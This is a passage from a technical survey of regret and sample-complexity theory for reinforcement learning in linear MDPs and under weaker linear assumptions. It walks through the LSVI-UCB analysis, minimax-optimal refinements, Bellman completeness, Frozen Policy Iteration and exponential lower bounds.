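With the notation ‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹} = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the size of this error by

√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) × ( ‖Σ φ_τ η_τ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} + √λ ‖w̄‖ ).

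The first factor is the one in the bonus, so β only has to exceed the bracket. The norm bounds in the definition of a linear MDP give ‖w̄‖ ≤ 2H√d. For the noise, the proof uses a self-normalised concentration bound that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. With probability at least 1 − δ, after any number n of samples,

‖Σ φ_τ η_τ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} ≤ H√(d log(1 + n/(λd)) + 2 log(1/δ)).

"Self-normalised" means the bound measures the accumulated noise against the Gram matrix of the same feature vectors. The bound holds even if the learner chooses its actions in response to earlier outcomes, as long as each η_τ has mean zero given the past. For a fixed V̂, β of order H√d would therefore be enough.

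But V̂ is not fixed. The learner computed it from the same episodes, including what happened after each s′_τ, so the noise in V̂(s′_τ) need not have mean zero once V̂ is known. The remedy is to prove the bound for every function that V̂ could turn out to be. There are infinitely many, but d weights and a d × d matrix determine each one. A finite grid of functions, called a cover, therefore comes within ε of all of them. Jin and colleagues bound the size N_ε of the grid by

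log N_ε ≤ d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d B²/(λε²)),

where L and B are the largest allowed values of ‖w‖ and β. Requiring the concentration bound to hold for the whole grid at once adds log N_ε, which is about d², to the log(1/δ) inside the square root. The noise bound rises from about H√d to about Hd. This is the source of the extra factor √d in the algorithm's regret, and it comes from the matrix in the bonus, since the weights alone would contribute only d to log N_ε.

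The number of states appears nowhere in this calculation.

If we assumed only that Q* is linear, the noise would obey the same bound, but the fitted value would have another error. Let b_τ be the gap between the mean of label τ and the best linear function. This error is φᵀΛ_h⁻¹ Σ φ_τ b_τ, which need not shrink as data accumulate. Even if the MDP is only slightly nonlinear, the regret bound of Jin and colleagues gains a term proportional to T.

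### Optimism by backward induction

The next claim is that Q_h ≥ Q*_h for every state, action and step. It holds trivially at step H + 1, where both are zero. If it holds at step h + 1, then V̂ is at least the optimal next-step value V*_{h+1} everywhere, and

w_h·φ + bonus ≥ w̄·φ = r_h + E[V̂(s′)] ≥ r_h + E[V*_{h+1}(s′)] = Q*_h.

The first inequality is the error bound just proved. The equality follows from the linearity of the backup. The second inequality holds in any MDP because a larger function has a larger average. The result still holds after capping because Q*_h never exceeds H.

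The argument can fail when only Q* is linear, as a small example shows. Suppose three actions in a state have feature vectors proportional to (1, 0), (1, ½) and (1, 1), give no immediate reward, and all have an optimal value of 0.5. The first leads to a state that the learner overvalues at 0.8, and the second to a state that it values correctly at 0.5. A regression on many trials of these two actions fits a straight line through 0.8 and 0.5, so it predicts 0.2 for the third action, which is 0.3 too low. After n trials of each of the first two actions, the bonus for the third is about β√(5/n), which eventually becomes too small to make up for this error. The learner may then stop trying the third action and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

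Linear transitions rule this out. The third feature vector is twice the second minus the first, so the third next-state distribution would have to be twice the second distribution minus the first. Here that would give the first action's next state a probability of −1, which is impossible. In a linear MDP, the extrapolated value is the average of V̂ under a valid probability distribution, so it cannot fall below the optimal value.

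### Regret as a sum of bonuses

The learner does not know the optimal value V*_1, but it can compute an optimistic estimate V̂_1, which is at least as large. If π^k is the policy in episode k, the loss V*_1 − V^{π^k}_1 is therefore at most V̂_1 − V^{π^k}_1, the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policy.

At each step, Q_h exceeds its own backup r_h + E[V̂(s′)] by at most twice the bonus, once for the regression error and once for the bonus itself. The true value of the policy satisfies the Bellman equation with the same reward and transitions. Subtracting the two shows that the overestimate at step h is at most twice the bonus plus the expected overestimate at step h + 1. Repeating this down to step H and adding up the episodes gives

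Regret(K) ≤ 2β Σ_k Σ_h √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) + 2H√(Tι),

where φ is the feature vector of the pair visited at step h of episode k. The last term covers the difference between expected visits and actual ones, and is of lower order. A policy can therefore lose a lot of reward only by visiting pairs with large bonuses, and each such visit makes similar bonuses smaller.

This step uses the error bound in both directions to show that the estimates are neither too low nor far too high. If only Q* were linear, the lasting error from the regression could enter at every step of every episode, and the regret bound would grow in proportion to K.

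### The elliptical potential lemma

It remains to show that the bonuses cannot stay large. Fix a step h, and let φ_k be the feature vector visited in episode k and Λ_k the Gram matrix before that visit. With λ ≥ 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1, the elliptical potential lemma states that

Σ_{k=1}^{K} φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k ≤ 2 log( det Λ_{K+1} / det Λ_1 ) ≤ 2d log(1 + K/(λd)).

The proof tracks the determinant of the Gram matrix. Each visit multiplies it by 1 + φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k. In the worked example, the determinant starts at 1 and the three visits multiply it by 2, 3/2 and 4/3, so it ends at 4. Because x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1, the sum of the terms φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k is at most twice the logarithm of the factor by which the determinant grows overall. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83, and the bound is 2 log 4 ≈ 2.77.

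The determinant of Λ_{K+1} is at most (λ + K/d)^d, because the matrix's eigenvalues add up to at most λd + K and their product is largest when they are all equal. The lemma is named after the ellipsoid of weight vectors that remain plausible, whose volume shrinks as the determinant grows.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots over K episodes is at most about √(dK) for each step, or H√(dK) for all steps together. Multiplying by β, which is about dH, gives

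dH × H√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T),

up to constants and logarithms, which is the regret bound of Jin and colleagues. In the tabular calculation the sum of 1/N was about SAH, with one counter for every state, action and step. Here d takes the place of SA.

The lemma uses only linear algebra and holds for any sequence of vectors with bounded norm, so it would still apply if we assumed only that Q* is linear. The bonuses would still shrink, but they would no longer bound the learner's errors.

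The average loss per episode falls to ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. For the system of twenty switches, with ten actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, the tabular formula gave 10¹³ episodes. If ten features were enough to make the system a linear MDP, the new formula would give 10¹¹. Adding ten more switches would multiply the tabular figure by a thousand but would not change the linear MDP figure if ten features were still enough.

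### Reaching the minimax rate

The minimax rate is the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee across all problems of a given kind. Jin and colleagues could not determine which power of d it contains. The standard hard examples for linear bandits violate the constraint that feature vectors lie on a single hyperplane, so the linear bandit lower bound does not carry over directly, and the tabular lower bound gives only √(dH²T). Later papers use a lower bound from Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2021) of order d√(H³K), or Hd√T, which is smaller than the regret bound for LSVI-UCB by a factor of √(dH).

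Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, traced this gap to two causes. One, which accounts for a factor of √H, is that the bonus allows for noise as large as H, the full range of the value function. The variances of the next-state values add up to only about H² over an episode, so the typical variance per step is about H, not H². Weighting each data point in the regression by the inverse of its estimated variance allows a smaller bonus, which saves the factor of √H.

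The extra factor of √d comes from the cover. To remove it, the proof splits V̂ into the optimal value function V* and the difference V̂ − V*. V* does not depend on the data, so it needs no cover, and the original noise bound with √d applies. The difference needs a cover, but it shrinks as learning proceeds, so it contributes only a lower-order term.

The weights are difficult to set because the algorithm fixes a data point's weight when it collects the point, but reuses that weight in later regressions with different functions V̂. The variance estimate behind the weight must remain valid for all of them. The version that Hu and colleagues published at ICML 2022 contained an error on this point. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) and *VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) independently identified the error and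 gave algorithms that avoid it. Hu and colleagues then repaired their algorithm with a technique from He and colleagues, and their corrected paper credits the other two groups as the first to reach the minimax rate.

In LSVI-UCB++, the algorithm of He and colleagues, the optimistic estimate V̂ never increases, because each new estimate is the minimum of the newly fitted function and the previous estimate. The gap between V̂ and V* therefore never widens, so an old bound on the variance of that gap stays valid. But a minimum over thousands of fitted functions would need a very large cover, so the algorithm updates its estimate only when the determinant of some Gram matrix has doubled since the last update. By the elliptical potential argument, this happens at most about dH log K times, which keeps the cover small and also means that the learner rarely changes its policy.

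The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret is about d√(H³K) for large K. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) clarifies when the rare updates happen and relaxes the normalisation of the variances, while keeping the same leading term in the regret.

Agarwal and colleagues obtain the same rate by maintaining additional estimates that are deliberately too high and too low. When rewards total at most 1 per episode, their regret bound is d√(HK) + d⁶H⁵. With ten features and 100 steps, the second term is 10¹⁶. Regret over K episodes cannot exceed K on this scale, so the bound is uninformative for the first 10¹⁶ episodes. The LSVI-UCB bound has a worse rate but becomes informative after about d³H², or 10⁷, episodes. The optimal rate therefore describes the very long run and does not show that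 the algorithm learns faster on a realistic amount of data.

### Longer horizons and more practical algorithms

*Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves a regret bound of about d^5.5 √K + d^6.5, in which H appears only inside logarithms, when the transitions are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1. The result is statistical, since the algorithm is computationally inefficient. Because of the high power of d, the leading term is smaller than d√(HK) only if H exceeds d⁹, which is a billion steps for ten features.

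Other recent work applies the theory to actor-critic methods, which are common in practice. In these methods, a critic estimates values and an actor stores and adjusts a policy. In *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026) proved guarantees for such a method without assuming that the data already cover the state space.

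In this actor-critic method, the critic solves the same kind of ridge regression as LSVI-UCB, but without an explicit bonus. It fits the weights by gradient descent with added random noise (Langevin Monte Carlo), repeats this about d times and takes the largest prediction. With enough repetitions, this prediction is optimistic with high probability. The actor chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(x(s,a)·θ), where x is a second feature map with d_x features. Earlier methods of this type defined the policy implicitly through stored value estimates, which required more computation for each action.

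| Algorithm | Episodes for accuracy ε, leading term |
|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | d³H⁴/ε² |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d²H³/ε² |
| Actor-critic, reusing all past data | (d⁴ + d²d_x)H⁴/ε² |
| Actor-critic, fresh data for every update | d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ |

The more practical algorithm thus has a weaker guarantee than LSVI-UCB. It also needs policy features that can closely approximate the critic's estimates, and a small set of state-action pairs that covers those features. Lin and colleagues extended the method to Atari video games, where it performed comparably to PPO and DQN, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. This result supports the algorithm's design but not the linear MDP assumption, because the theorems do not cover the extension to Atari.

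### Why theorists use the model

The linear MDP includes the tabular MDP, with d = SA, and the linear bandit, with H = 1, so a single proof covers exploration in both. The general bound can be looser than a specialised one. With d = SA, even the minimax rate Hd√T becomes HSA√T, which is worse than the tabular rate √(H²SAT) by a factor of √(SA).

The model also allows fast computation. LSVI-UCB was the first algorithm for linear MDPs with polynomial running time and sample complexity that needed neither a simulator nor further assumptions. Jin and colleagues note that a naive adaptation of linear bandit algorithms would have regret exponential in H. In linear mixture MDPs, as He and colleagues point out, algorithms may have to average over the next states of every base model, which can require heavy computation or be intractable. In a linear MDP, the learner fits the value function directly.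 The running time still grows with the number of actions, because the algorithm maximises over them.

Most importantly for large problems, the number of states, S, appears in neither the regret bound nor the running time. It can still affect both through the feature dimension, d, if an environment with more states needs more features to make its transitions linear. Jin and colleagues concede that assuming linear transitions could be strong in practice, and Krishnamurthy also calls the assumption quite strong.

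## Weaker assumptions that still allow sample-efficient learning

A linear MDP constrains the probability of every next state, but a learner only needs the values that follow from those probabilities. Two weaker assumptions constrain the values directly. Linear Bellman completeness constrains the functions that value iteration computes, and linear Q^π-realisability constrains the action-values of policies. Under either assumption, polynomially many episodes are enough to find a near-optimal policy, but researchers have achieved polynomial running time only under extra conditions such as deterministic transitions.

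### How the assumptions are ordered

An MDP is linear Bellman complete if, for every step h and every weight vector θ, some weight vector θ′ satisfies

r_h(s,a) + E[ max_{a′} ⟨φ(s′,a′), θ⟩ | s,a ] = ⟨φ(s,a), θ′⟩ for all s and a.

Setting θ = 0 shows that the rewards must be linear. Linear Q^π-realisability instead requires that, for every policy π and step h, some weight vector θ^π_h satisfies Q^π_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ^π_h⟩ for all s and a.

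A linear MDP satisfies both completeness and linear Q^π-realisability, and each implies linear Q*-realisability. Under completeness, value iteration started from the zero function produces a linear function at every step and ends with Q*. Under linear Q^π-realisability, Q* is linear because the assumption covers an optimal policy, if one exists.

None of these implications holds in reverse, as some two-step examples show. The first, adapted from *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024), has a single feature. In the starting state, action a has feature 0.5 and leads to state x, and action b has feature 1 and leads to state y. The two actions in x have features 0.5 and 0, and the two in y have features 1 and 0. Only the second step can give a reward. The backup of a weight θ is 0.5 × max(θ, 0) for a and max(θ,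 0) for b, which is linear in the feature, with weight θ′ = max(θ, 0). The transitions are not linear, because a reaches x with probability 1 and b has twice the feature of a, so linearity would require b to reach x with probability 2.

If all rewards are zero, every policy has value zero, so this MDP satisfies both weaker assumptions without being a linear MDP. If each second-step reward equals the action's feature, the MDP is still complete, but linear Q^π-realisability fails. Under a policy that picks the better action in x and the worse one in y, the value of a is 0.5 and the value of b is 0, whereas a linear function would give b twice the value of a.

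*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case. Two actions in state s₁ share the feature vector e₁ = (1, 0, 0). One leads to s₂ and the other to s₃, where the only available actions have features e₂ and e₃ respectively. If both routes earn the same total reward, every policy's action-values are linear in the features. But a linear function can assign any values to s₂ and s₃. When those values differ, the function's Bellman backup usually differs between the two actions in s₁, so it is not linear, because those actions have identical features.

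Linear Q*-realisability can hold without linear Q^π-realisability or completeness. Suppose two actions in the starting state both have feature 1 and give no reward. One leads to state x, where one action has feature 1 and reward 1 and the other has feature 0 and reward 0. The other starting action leads to state y, where every action has feature 1 and reward 1. Then Q* is linear with weight 1 at both steps. A policy that picks the worse action in x gives the two starting actions different values even though they have the same feature, which violates linear Q^π-realisability. The backup of θ = −1 is 0 for the starting action that leads to x and −1 for the one that leads to y, which violates completeness.

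The weaker assumptions can also need far fewer features than a linear MDP. In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) consider a chain where the learner starts in the middle and can move left, move right or stay. Only the two ends give rewards, and the learner has just enough time to reach one by moving in the same direction at every step. Two features suffice for both weaker assumptions, one for always moving right and one for always moving left. A linear MDP would need more features as the chain gets longer, because the action "stay" maps each state to itself, so the rank of the transition matrix grows with the number of states.

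| Assumption | What must be linear in φ | Episodes needed online | Polynomial-time online algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Transition probabilities and rewards | Polynomial | Yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | The backup of every linear function | Polynomial | For few actions, for deterministic transitions, or if every feature direction is reachable |
| Linear Q^π-realisability | The action-values of every policy | Polynomial | For deterministic transitions |
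| Linear Q*-realisability | The optimal action-values | Exponential in the worst case | None in general, unless NP = RP |

The condition NP = RP would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### What linear Bellman completeness covers

*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2025) points out that linear Bellman completeness covers the linear quadratic regulator from control theory. This important model is not a linear MDP. Its features are a constant and all products of two entries of the state and action.

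Take a state and an action that are single numbers, with s′ = s + a + noise, noise variance σ², and reward −s² − a². The features are s², sa, a² and 1. At the last step Q* = −s² − a², so the best action is 0 and the value is −s². One step earlier,

Q* = −s² − a² − E[(s + a + noise)²] = −2s² − 2sa − 2a² − σ²,

which is linear in the four features. The best action is now a = −s/2, and the value is −1.5s² − σ², which is again quadratic in s.

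The same calculation works in general. If a quadratic function of s and a is concave in a, its maximum over a is quadratic in s, and the average of that maximum over the next state is quadratic in s and a. Without concavity, the maximum can be infinite, so Wu and colleagues restrict the claim to a convex subset of the linear functions. With n state variables and m action variables there are (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2 + 1 features, or 92 for ten state variables and three action variables. Linear Q^π-realisability fails with these features, because a policy that depends irregularly on s usually has a non-quadratic action-value function.

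Unlike the other assumptions, completeness can fail when a feature is added, because the new feature creates more functions whose backups must be linear. In the example from Ke and colleagues, suppose s₂ and s₃ share one feature vector and give the same reward, and the two actions in s₁ also give equal rewards. Every linear function then has the same value in s₂ and s₃, so the backup is the same for both actions in s₁ and the MDP is complete. Now add a feature that equals 1 only in s₃. The function that equals this feature has value 0 in s₂ and 1 in s₃, so its backup differs between the two actions in s₁. That backup cannot be linear because the two actions still have identical features.

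In a linear MDP, or under linear Q^π-realisability, the learner could give the new feature a weight of zero. Ke and colleagues consider completeness's sensitivity to added features a serious drawback in practice. The function approximator may be a neural network with billions of parameters, and choosing exactly the right features may be intractable.

### Why exploration bonuses stop working

Completeness means that each regression in value iteration has a linear target. With a simulator, or with data that already cover the feature space well, least-squares value iteration without a bonus is efficient in both samples and time. Online, the learner must also explore, and the exploration bonus in LSVI-UCB makes its value estimates nonlinear, so completeness no longer guarantees a linear target for the next regression.

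Golowich and Moitra show the problem with one feature. Two actions in the starting state both have feature 1. The first leads to a state whose actions have features 1 and −1. The second leads, with equal probability, to a state with features 2 and 0 or to one with features −2 and 0. The backup of θ is |θ| for the first action, and for the second it is

½ max(2θ, 0) + ½ max(−2θ, 0) = |θ|.

The MDP is therefore complete. But with a single feature, the LSVI-UCB bonus is proportional to |φ|. The largest bonus at the next step is one unit after the first action and two units after the second, so the backed-up bonus differs between two actions that have the same feature, and no linear regression can fit both.

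Capping values at H causes the same problem. In the earlier example with x and y, the weight θ = 4 gives values of 2 and 4. Capping at H = 2 makes both values 2, but a linear backup would have to be twice as large for b as for a. In a linear MDP, neither the bonus nor the cap causes this problem.

Zanette and colleagues' algorithm, ELEANOR, applies optimism to the weights instead of adding bonuses. At each step h it uses the weights w̄_h = ŵ_h + ξ_h, where ŵ_h is the ridge-regression solution and ξ_h is any vector with √(ξ_hᵀΛ_hξ_h) below a fixed bound. It chooses ξ_1, …, ξ_H together to maximise the estimated value of the starting state. The estimate remains linear at every step but is guaranteed to be optimistic only at the starting state.

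For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound is about dH²√K. This is smaller than the bound for LSVI-UCB by a factor of √d because the cover in the proof no longer has to include the matrix in the bonus. The bound matches a lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, in a setting where a single reward can be as large as the total reward for an episode. If completeness holds only approximately, the regret bound gains a term proportional to the inherent Bellman error.

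These results concern only sample complexity. Each ŵ_h depends on w̄_{h+1} through a maximum over actions, so choosing all the ξ_h together is a nonconvex problem with no known efficient solution. Golowich and Moitra list several other sample-efficient algorithms for this setting, including OLIVE and GOLF, that have the same difficulty.

### Polynomial-time algorithms for special cases

FRANCIS, which Zanette and coauthors also published in 2020, runs in polynomial time if every direction in feature space can be reached by some policy. In the tabular case, this condition fails if even one state is almost unreachable.

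Golowich and Moitra dropped this condition and allowed random transitions. They replaced the LSVI-UCB bonus with

F(s) = E_w[ max_a ⟨w, φ(s,a)⟩ ],

where w is a random weight vector from a normal distribution with mean zero and larger variance in directions that the data cover poorly. For each fixed w the maximum has a linear backup, by completeness, so the average over w does too. In the example above with features ±1, 2 and −2, if w has variance 1, this bonus is about 0.80 in all three of the possible next states, so its backup is the same for both actions.

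The bonuses must still be capped, because otherwise they would grow exponentially with H. The regression labels at step h include all later bonuses, so the bonus at step h must be larger than their sum by a factor polynomial in d. Golowich and Moitra constructed a truncation that preserves linear backups, but it can make the bonus larger than the one in LSVI-UCB by a factor of order poly(d, H)^A. The resulting algorithm uses (HdA/ε)^{O(A)} samples and time, which is polynomial for any fixed number of actions A but exponential in A. With ten features, 100 steps, ten actions and ε = 1, the bound would be 10⁴⁰ even if the exponent were exactly A.

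Their theorem also requires that any linear function with values between −1 and 1 has weights of bounded size. Wu and colleagues object that this can fail even in very simple problems. If a state-action pair has a very short feature vector but a value near 1, the function's weight vector must be very long, and completeness alone does not limit its length.

Wu and colleagues removed both restrictions for deterministic transitions, while still allowing random rewards and random starting states. Their algorithm explores by adding random noise to the regression weights, but only in directions orthogonal to every feature vector in the data. Since each state-action pair has a single next state, the backed-up values contain no transition noise, and a regression can recover them exactly within the span of the data. Adding noise there would only introduce errors, which could grow exponentially over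 the steps. If an episode visits a feature vector outside the span, the span gains a dimension, which can happen at most d times at each step. The expected regret is about d^{5/2}H^{5/2} + d²H^{3/2}√K.

That algorithm still needs a subroutine that maximises φ(s,a)·θ over all states and actions, which can be infeasible when there are many states. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't need this subroutine. For each step, the algorithm keeps a subspace of feature directions that it has found policies to reach. It then sets an artificial reward equal to the component of φ along some direction outside the subspace, and uses value iteration to find a policy that maximises this reward. If the policy often produces feature vectors outside the subspace, the algorithm adds a new direction,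 which can happen at most d times per step. Once the subspace covers nearly everything reachable, the algorithm estimates the weights of the real rewards and uses them to plan.

With finitely many actions, this method uses polynomially many samples and runs in polynomial time without any special subroutine. With infinitely many actions, the only subroutine it needs is one that finds the best action in a given state, which LSVI-UCB also needs. The theorem still assumes that the weights of the one-step rewards have norm at most √d, but it does not bound the weights of the action-values.

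The number of episodes required is polynomial but impractically large. With the theorem's parameters, a single test for a new direction takes on the order of d⁶H⁶/ε² episodes. For ten features and 100 steps, that is 10¹⁸ episodes even when ε is close to 1, compared with about 10¹¹ for LSVI-UCB in a linear MDP.

For random transitions and many actions, it remains open whether any algorithm can learn under linear Bellman completeness with samples and time polynomial in d, H, A and 1/ε. The methods for deterministic transitions rely on exact regression. With random transitions, the labels are noisy, the learner can only estimate which directions are reachable, and small gaps in its coverage at one step can grow at later steps. Proofs for some other models can ignore states that are very hard to reach by treating them as dead ends. Mhammedi and colleagues explain that this technique is not available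 here, and Golowich and Moitra give the reason: changing the MDP this way can destroy completeness.

### Linear action-values for every policy

Linear Q^π-realisability suits policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the current policy's values and switching to a policy that is greedy with respect to those estimates. The learner never needs the backup of an arbitrary linear function. However, the assumption must hold for every policy. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) shows that computational efficiency is no longer guaranteed when the assumption holds only for a restricted class of policies.

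Polynomial-time algorithms for linearly q^π-realizable MDPs have existed for some years when the learner has a simulator that can return to earlier states. For online learning, even polynomial sample complexity was an open problem until Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, worked out how such an MDP can differ from a linear one. They define the range of a state as the largest difference in action-value between two of its actions under any policy. They prove that if every state has a range of at least some α > 0, the MDP is linear, with weights whose size grows as 1/α.

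With finitely many states, this follows from the subtraction that Jin and colleagues used for their partial converse. If two policies differ only in their action in a state x at step h + 1, the difference between their action-values for a pair (s,a) at step h is

P_h(x | s,a) × (the difference in value between the two actions in x).

This product is linear in φ, and dividing it by the value difference in x shows that P_h(x | s,a) is also linear in φ. The division fails if the two actions are always equally good, and it produces very large weights if they are nearly so.

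The transitions into such a state can therefore be nonlinear, but the choice of action there hardly matters. Weisz and colleagues illustrate this with a start state whose two actions have the same feature, 1. The first gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, from which every action leads to the final state with no further reward. The second gives 0.5 and leads to s₃, from which every action gives another 0.5 and leads to the same final state. This MDP is not linear, because the two starting actions share a feature but have different rewards and transitions. If we skip s₂ and s₃ by taking any fixed action there and adding up the rewards, both starting actions lead to the final state with a total reward of 1, so the shortened MDP is linear.

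The learner does not know in advance which states to skip. SkippyEleanor, the algorithm of Weisz and colleagues, starts with a guess at the set of possible weight vectors θ^π_h and uses it to estimate the range of any state. It then runs a modified version of ELEANOR that skips low-range states and decides borderline cases at random. If the observed rewards are inconsistent with the guess, the algorithm narrows the set of weight vectors and repeats the round. It makes at most about d such corrections per step.

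The algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy after about H¹¹d⁷/ε² steps of interaction. This shows that polynomially many samples suffice, but with d = 10 features and a horizon of H = 100, the formula gives 10²⁹ steps at ε = 1. The algorithm also requires ELEANOR's intractable optimisation. Ke and colleagues cite a later algorithm by Mhammedi that replaces this optimisation with a classification subroutine, but the subroutine can be NP-hard to implement.

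### Frozen Policy Iteration

Ke and colleagues gave the first online algorithm that is efficient in both samples and time under linear Q^π-realisability in MDPs with deterministic transitions. Rewards and starting states may be random.

The main obstacle is that data become outdated when the policy changes. Suppose the learner tries action a in state s, then follows its policy and collects a total reward of 3. If it later changes its action in some state along that path, 3 may no longer be a fair estimate of the value of a in s. A simulator would let the learner return to s and try again, but an online learner with random starting states may never see s again.

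In its basic version, Frozen Policy Iteration sets a threshold η and works as follows.

1. For each step h, the algorithm keeps an ordered list of state-action pairs, each with the total reward that followed. A pair counts as covered if √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) ≤ η, where Λ_h is the Gram matrix of the list. This is the same measure of uncertainty as in the LSVI-UCB bonus.
2. In each state, the learner takes an uncovered action if there is one. If all actions are covered, it takes the one with the largest estimated value.
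3. After the episode, the algorithm finds the last step at which the learner took an uncovered action. It adds only that pair to the list, along with the total reward from that step to the end, and discards the rest of the episode.
4. To estimate values in a state, the algorithm runs a regression on only the part of the list that existed when all of that state's actions first became covered. It ignores later additions, so the learner's choice in that state never changes again. The state is "frozen".

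Under these rules, each recorded total reward remains an unbiased estimate of its state-action pair's value under the current policy. After the last uncovered action, the learner visits only states where all actions are covered, and its choices in those states are frozen. Because transitions are deterministic, every later policy would follow the same path from the recorded pair. The noise bound used for LSVI-UCB therefore applies without a covering argument.

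The learner could still be missing a better action in a state it has not explored. Suppose an optimal path passes through a fully covered state and later reaches an unexplored one, where some actions are uncovered. Consider policies that follow this path to the unexplored state and differ only in what they do there. The recorded data fit all of these policies equally well, so under linear Q^π-realisability they must have nearly the same value at the covered state. With deterministic transitions, any difference in value at the unexplored state would carry over in full to the covered one, so the choice of action at the unexplored state must matter very little. The unexplored state thus behaves much like the low-range states of Weisz and colleagues.

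The elliptical potential lemma limits each list to about d/η² entries, so at most about Hd/η² episodes add an entry. In every other episode, the learner's estimates are accurate to about √(dH) × η at each step, so it loses about H√(dH) × η in total. If η is chosen to make this loss equal ε, the learner loses more than ε in at most about d²H⁴/ε² episodes. With ten features, 100 steps and ε = 1, this bound is about 10¹⁰ episodes.

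A fixed threshold does not give regret of order √K, so the full algorithm runs several copies with thresholds ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each copy explores only actions that the copies with larger thresholds have not ruled out as clearly worse. The regret is about dH³√K, and the running time grows as HK²A times a polynomial in d. For H = 1 the regret becomes d√K, the optimal rate for linear bandits. Ke and colleagues attribute the high power of H to the need to keep the best action available at every threshold.

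They also tested a simplified version of the basic algorithm on two pole-balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum. Over five runs, it performed better on average with freezing than without. The randomness in these tasks comes mainly from the starting position, so the tasks fit the assumption of deterministic transitions, but the results do not test whether every policy's values are linear in the features.

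The argument for freezing fails when transitions are random, because a single episode shows only one of the paths that can follow a state-action pair. Other paths may pass through states where the policy will still change, so the recorded total could become outdated even though every state on the observed path is frozen. Whether a polynomial-time online algorithm exists for linear Q^π-realisability with random transitions is still an open problem.

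## When only the optimal value function is linear

Linear Q*-realisability, the weakest of the linear assumptions, requires only that some weight vector θ* satisfies Q*(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ*⟩ for every state and action. A learner that knows the d entries of θ* can act optimally, so it was long unclear whether this assumption alone allows sample-efficient learning. It does in a linear bandit, where episodes last a single step. For longer episodes, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that some problems require exponentially many samples, even if Q* is exactly linear and the learner has a simulator.

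### Errors that multiply at every step

A natural algorithm treats the problem as H linear bandits and solves them from the last step backwards. At the last step, Q* is the expected reward, so the learner can sample rewards at roughly d well-chosen state-action pairs and fit the weights by least squares. It then uses the fitted function to label data for the step before, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. Weisz and colleagues show that this version of least-squares value iteration finds an ε-optimal policy with about H⁵(2d)^{H+1}/ε² simulator calls.

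The number of calls is exponential in H because each regression can magnify the error from the following step. If a feature vector equals twice one sampled vector minus another, errors of 0.1 in the two sampled values can produce an error of 0.3 in the prediction. The analysis allows for a factor of up to 2 + √(2d) per step. With ten features, this is about 6.5, or about 10⁸¹ over 100 steps. In a linear MDP, the mean of the labels is exactly linear in the features whatever the learner's estimate of the next values, so errors add across steps rather than multiply.

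A cleverer algorithm might conceivably avoid this growth, but the lower bound shows that exponential cost is unavoidable in the worst case.

### One hidden action among exponentially many

The proof hides a single best action among a very large number of actions. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular, but exponentially many can be nearly so. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, there are about e^{γ²d/8} unit vectors whose pairwise dot products lie between −γ and γ. The construction gives each action a its own such vector v_a, with d − 1 entries, so γ = 1/5 allows about e^{(d−1)/200} actions.

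The MDP is a tree in which each state records the actions taken so far. One action, a*, is the best choice in every state, but the learner does not know which action it is.

- Taking a* earns a reward and leads to a chain of states with no further rewards.
- Repeating an earlier action leads to the same chain but earns nothing.
- Before the last step, any other action earns nothing and leads one level deeper into the tree.
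- At the last step, any other action earns 1 with probability at most 2^{−H}/3, and otherwise 0.

In a long episode, a* is worth about 0.53 at the first step and every other action is worth between 0.13 and 0.27, so a learner that does not find a* loses a lot. But at the last step, the values of all actions lie within 2^{−H} of one another.

Linearity has to hold at both ends. At step h, the feature vector of an action a not yet taken is

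φ_h(s,a) = (c_h, 2^{H−h+1} σ_{s,a} v_a), with weights θ* = (2^{−H}/3) × (1, v_{a*}).

Here c_h is a constant for each step and σ_{s,a} is a scaling factor between 1/5 and 1. The value of an action depends on the dot product v_a·v_{a*}, which equals 1 for a* and is at most 1/5 for every other action. The factor 2^{H−h+1} makes differences in value roughly double with each step back from the end. The scaling factors ensure that the Bellman equation holds, so that an action a other than a* is worth as much as taking a* on the next step. Weisz and colleagues calculate each σ_{s,a} as though a itself were the hidden action, so the features are the same whichever action is best and contain no information about which one it is.

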